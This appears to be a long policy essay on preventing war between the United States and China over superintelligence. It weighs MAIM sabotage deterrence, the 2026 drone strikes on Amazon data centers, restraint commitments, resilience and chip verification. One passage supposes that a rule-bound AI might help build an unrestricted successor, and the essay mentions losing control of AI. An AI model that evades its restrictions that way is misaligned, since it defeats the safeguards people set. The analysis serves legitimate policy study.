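Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger: radar and satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, and the victim usually knows who is responsible. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no comparable trigger, because progress comes in small steps, much of it is hard to see, and governments regard training a model as a normal activity.

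In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja name one red line, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They say that, by most forecasts, this process would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact limits. For example, American generals have suggested that the United States might use nuclear weapons after a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

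The power grid is a weak comparison because a country can stay well clear of that red line by not attacking power grids at all. To stay well clear of a line somewhere in the middle of AI research, it would have to give up work that everyone accepts as legitimate. When Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had started to improve itself across the industry, neither government publicly treated this as crossing a line, although people were presumably still doing much of the work.

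In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that a red line at full automation comes dangerously late, because very little might separate an AI that writes software on its own from one that can disable a nuclear arsenal. He would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Rivals could detect these activities more easily, but enforcing such a limit would stop advanced AI altogether and delay its benefits.

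Abecassis also finds the argument for inspections circular. MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspection, but a government can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it could detect only through inspection. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM paper acknowledges. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with vague limits and make them more precise through talks. That might work only while lax security lets spies see a good deal.

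Hendrycks and Khoja have a better reply to the charge that sabotage based on poor intelligence could start a war. They say the danger comes from racing to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. The earlier example partly supports them, since a frightened government attacked on a 23 percent suspicion without any doctrine of sabotage. But a doctrine would give officials prepared plans and a reason to use them. Rehman and colleagues warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

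### Would sabotage stop a project?

Attackers may be able to delay an AI project but not stop it. Developers closely monitor a model's performance during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Physical damage might also be incomplete. Abecassis says that Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Wildeford and Delaney add that companies could rebuild, move their work elsewhere or spread it over many sites.

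Sabotage that doesn't always succeed might not deter governments from racing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, mutual restraint at 50, and racing but having its project sabotaged at 40. It will race unless sabotage would succeed more than 83 percent of the time. Rehman and colleagues objected that a country that halts its own program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys. If the government therefore values restraint at 40 too, it will race unless sabotage is certain to succeed.

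A threat to damage more than the AI project would be a stronger deterrent. If sabotage and the attacks that followed left the government with an outcome worth 20, and restraint were again worth 50, sabotage would need to succeed only about 63 percent of the time to deter it. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on such wider threats, but they would also bring back the risk of a general war, which MAIM was supposed to reduce.

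Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could still help if it failed to deter a determined government. That government would have to spend heavily to protect its project, and might choose less threatening kinds of research. If it ignored repeated warnings and refused to talk, its rivals would also have better evidence of its intentions. This is plausible, though a government might be protecting its AI only because its rivals had threatened to sabotage it.

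Even a short delay could matter a good deal between near-equal powers. In the IAPS paper, Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it sets American AI back by at least six months, which is close to most estimates of the current American lead. A successful attack could therefore put China ahead, giving the United States the same reason to sabotage China. Abecassis has often seen this in tabletop exercises, where the two sides kept sabotaging each other and both programs slowed but neither stopped. He considers this outcome stable. Real governments might find it harder to tolerate, particularly if people died.

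### The attacks on Amazon in the Gulf

Data centers are vulnerable to physical attack. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another damaged a third in Bahrain when it landed nearby, according to Amazon's statement in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The Uptime Institute, which studies data centers, calls this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale, or very large, cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The article also reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's cloud.

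Amazon, one of the world's richest companies, divides its cloud in each region into separate zones so that customers can keep running if one fails. Iran used fairly cheap drones to knock out two of the three zones in the Emirates. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports outages in banking and payments, and *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* adds ride sharing, food delivery and business software.

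Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* describes these attacks as part of a barrage against Gulf states in response to the American and Israeli strikes of the day before, so they were not preventive. Iran was already at war, its targets were close by, and neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons. The outages also don't show that such an attack would set back a leading AI program, because a company can lose a building that serves customers in one region and continue training its models in another.

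The attacks do support Delaney's point that AI is closely tied to the rest of the economy, so a strike on it could look more hostile than the attacker intended. Amazon's cloud also runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude for the American military, which did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations. An American or Chinese government whose banks and military systems failed at the same time would have trouble believing that its rival only wanted to slow down AI research.

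### Escalation and messages

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would carry out a threat of sabotage. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that a country that reached superintelligence before the attack came could prevent it.

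Hendrycks and Khoja reply that ideas about acceptable conduct change with the strategic situation. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for total dominance through superintelligence as an aggressive act, possibly an act of war, and sabotaging it as self-defense. But the American and Chinese governments would have to agree on this in advance. If Beijing thought it was defending itself while Washington thought China had attacked American companies, the argument would justify retaliation by both.

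The same reply argues that MAIM doesn't require anyone to know who carried out an attack, because the aim is to disable a project. Anonymous sabotage can do that, but the escalation ladder also relies on early acts of sabotage to warn a rival to stop. A warning works only if the rival knows who sent it and why, and the small, deniable measures at the bottom of the ladder may not make that clear.

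Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American attacks on Iran's nuclear program. The comparison is less convincing now, because the much larger war of 2026 began five months after they published it.

In the IAPS paper, Delaney starts from his 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power. If it does, he sees a 60 percent chance that it will take effective action against American AI, and if it acts, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Together, these give MAIM about a 25 percent chance of working as predicted and imply about a 17 percent chance that China acts and the United States does not back down. The numbers are one researcher's guesses, and they are not estimates of the chance of war, because the actions he has in mind start with cyberattacks.

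### Promising restraint

If China's main fear is what the United States would do with superintelligence, Washington could try to show that it would not use the technology to destroy other governments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how it might do this and so solve Powell's commitment problem. The paper identifies two obstacles. A penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a country that superintelligence has made far richer and stronger. Even if American leaders are sincere now, power might change them, or voters might replace them.

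Simply spending money to show good intentions would not help. Suppose avoiding a preventive attack is worth 50 to a peaceful government and 90 to one that secretly plans to dominate the world once it is strong enough. The aggressive government will match any sum the peaceful one is willing to spend. Patell and Guest therefore prefer measures that leave a government worse off only if it breaks its promise.

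Breaking a public promise damages a country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and a dominant United States might not care what other countries thought. A promise could be more convincing if breaking it also meant material losses. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them over the internet. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. But a state with superintelligence might decide that an attack was worth losing the chips, or might be able to take them back by force.

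Other measures would make an attack difficult rather than expensive. AI developers could build models that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, or the armed forces could build weapons that fire only in response to aggression. Patell and Guest point out that developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, that China would have to be sure there were no secret models without the restriction, and that an AI that obeyed the rule might help design a successor that didn't. AI could also invent useful technologies that people later turned into weapons without its help.

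Some smaller steps are possible now. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and could tighten the rules that let a president delay telling most of its members about covert action. The Defense Department could allow more oversight of its most secret programs when they involve AI-designed weapons. Patell and Guest warn that this last step might alarm China by suggesting that such weapons were coming soon.

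None of these steps would reassure a government that was certain the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and use it. Patell and Guest point out that real governments are likely to be less certain. Suppose China thinks there is a 70 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States will gain it if it is possible, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy China's government. The combined probability is about 34 percent, which is above the 23 percent at which the state in the earlier example attacked. If American restraint reduced the 80 percent estimate to 40 percent, the combined probability would fall to about 17 percent, and China would wait.

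Hendrycks and Khoja say that states can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them, and the IAPS paper says it is hard to imagine a promise that would still bind a dominant United States. These are good objections to relying on promises alone, but weaker ones to using promises to change a doubtful government's mind. Restraint also doesn't reduce the danger of losing control of AI. Patell and Guest consider only American commitments, but if the United States and China are nearly equal, Washington would presumably want similar assurances from Beijing.

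### Surviving the transition

Mazarr instead expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would give a country complete dominance. Based on this forecast, his *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends a four-part strategy called Resilient Equilibrium.

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs.
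- The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI, and on accidents and misuse.
- It would keep investing in AI so that it did not fall far behind.
- It would make its society harder to damage, by dispersing and protecting AI facilities, improving cybersecurity and preparing to keep essential services running after an attack.

Mazarr makes resilience central because he thinks MAIM is based on a misunderstanding of the Cold War. In his view, peace between the superpowers depended on forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, whereas MAIM would make each side's AI permanently easy to attack. Resilience would reduce the incentive to strike first in a crisis, because neither government would fear losing everything in the first hours.

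Protection could make preventive war more or less likely. A government that can't damage a rival's AI with a small attack may decide not to attack at all. But Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer open war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. Protection also takes time to build, and a rival that saw the work in progress might attack before it was complete, for the same reason that declining states fight while they still can. This danger would be small if protection improved gradually and the rival had other reasons for confidence, which is why Mazarr combines protection with assurances.

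His forecast matters as much as his strategy because protecting the losing side's data centers won't stop the other side from pulling ahead in an intelligence explosion.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for an AI industry that can survive attack and for defenses against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The aim is for the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The name recalls nuclear forces that can "ride out" an attack and still retaliate.

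This fits Fearon's view that nuclear powers can respond to new threats with decoys and other countermeasures. In the bargaining example, defenses raise what a country can expect tomorrow if its rival reaches AGI first, which is the most direct way to weaken its motive to attack. But some defenses, such as a strong missile shield, could make China doubt its own deterrent. The defenses must also keep up with weapons that AI may be improving quickly.

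### Separating military from civilian AI

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose focusing on the uses of AI, because they think traditional arms control can't limit AI itself. Nuclear weapons depend on specialized plants that inspectors can recognize. Civilian and military AI often do the same things on the same equipment, so an inspector checking for military work would have to examine a country's commercial secrets as well as its armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

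One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies that would set standards to make military AI recognizable, such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety procedures. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved products, help with the cost of meeting the standards, and bar holdouts from profitable markets. The cartel wouldn't need every country to join, but it would do little for relations between the United States and China unless both took part.

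If the standards worked, they would address the problem Jervis described, that preparations for attack and defense look alike. A country could build more commercial data centers without alarming its rival, and the rival would have some warning when military AI began to spread. At present, commercial and military uses are closely mixed. The American military, for example, uses Amazon's commercial cloud.

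Clear labels would do less to ease fears of superintelligence. An intelligence explosion could happen entirely inside a civilian company, on civilian chips, and the government could take over the result later. The cartel might therefore reduce ordinary military suspicion without addressing the possibility that frightens governments most. It would be more useful in a long competition over AI weapons than in a short race to superintelligence.

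### Verification and what it gives away

Many of these proposals would work better if governments could check what their rivals were doing, and an agreement to stop building superintelligence would depend on such checks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe AI. In describing a trust dilemma, Katzke and Futerman also assume that verification can make such cooperation possible.

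Patell and Guest explain that a rival needs to know that the AI systems it has been told about have the limits their owner claims, and that there are no powerful systems it hasn't been told about. Counting chips is useful for detecting undeclared systems, because only a few factories make the most advanced chips and training a leading model takes very large numbers of them. Governments could record where the chips go and compare the total with what they find in declared data centers.

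Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is. Their computer would send a coded message that only that chip could answer, and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a thousandth of a second. If the reply arrives in four thousandths of a second, the signal has traveled at most 1,200 kilometers there and back, so the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. This can show that a chip hasn't left the country, but not what it is computing.

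To check that, inspectors would have to visit data centers or rely on special equipment inside them. Suppose a country has 100 declared data centers, 5 of which are breaking an agreement, and inspectors choose 20 at random. They have about a 68 percent chance of visiting at least one of the 5. If a government starts out 60 percent sure that its rival is complying, one inspection that finds nothing should make it about 82 percent sure, and a second should make it about 94 percent sure. That is slightly above the roughly 92 percent that a government fearing for its survival needed in the earlier stag hunt before it would hold back.

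The example assumes that inspectors always recognize a violation and that no data centers are secret. Neither is true yet. Patell and Guest say the technology for verifying what AI systems can do is fairly undeveloped. They also cite an estimate that hardware able to enforce limits on AI might take "several years" to develop.

Inspection can also put the inspected side at risk. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020) that monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit, and that many agreements fail for this reason. During the UN inspections of Iraq in the 1990s, American intelligence reportedly used the inspectors' access to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. An inspector at an AI company might learn how it trained its model, where its most important computers are, and what those computers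 depend on.

Near-equality makes the risk to secrets worse. A single discovery could be worth the whole American lead, so the United States might lose its advantage through one careless inspection. Most of the world's best AI chips are American designs, and China worries that a chip that sends its location to an inspector might also send data to American intelligence. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip it sold there.

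Governments could limit what they reveal. Equipment in a data center might report only whether the work there obeyed the rules, and both countries could help build it so that neither had to trust the other's version. They could also begin by disclosing less sensitive facts, such as the total number of chips, and keep their algorithms secret. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 is an even smaller step, since it is for reporting accidents and requires no inspections.

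### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Cause of war it addresses | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | One side gaining a decisive lead | Projects that rivals can observe and damage, and agreed red lines | Sabotage may only delay a project, and could start a war |
| Demonstrating restraint | Fear of how the winner will use its power | Promises that stay costly or impossible to break | A dominant state may no longer care about the cost |
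| Resilient Equilibrium | Fear of a sudden attack, and confidence that an attack would work | Mutual promises, good intelligence and protected AI facilities | It offers less if AI advances suddenly |
| AGI Rideout | Fear of being helpless if a rival reaches AGI first | Defenses that keep up with AI-enabled weapons | Some defenses may threaten the rival's deterrent |
| AI cartel | Confusion between military and civilian AI | Standards that both powers and their companies enforce | Superintelligence could come from a civilian laboratory |
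| Verified halt | The race itself, and the shift in power it would bring | Reliable checks on chips, data centers and secret projects | Inspections may expose secrets and targets |

Some of these proposals conflict. The IAPS paper recommends that those who want MAIM to work build data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and not seek the highest level of cybersecurity. It recommends that those who want the United States to be able to race instead harden its data centers, spread its computing over many sites and promise severe retaliation. A country that partly followed both approaches might appear to be preparing to break out while remaining easy to attack.

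Protection and inspection are easier to combine. A well-defended data center can admit inspectors, provided that what they report doesn't help anyone attack it. Delaney recommends verification research whether or not governments accept MAIM, and Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes it among measures worth taking even if AI never automates its own research. The work would need to start soon, because if the most useful hardware takes several years to develop and Brundage is right about how quickly AI will improve, governments may have to negotiate before they have the means to check an agreement.
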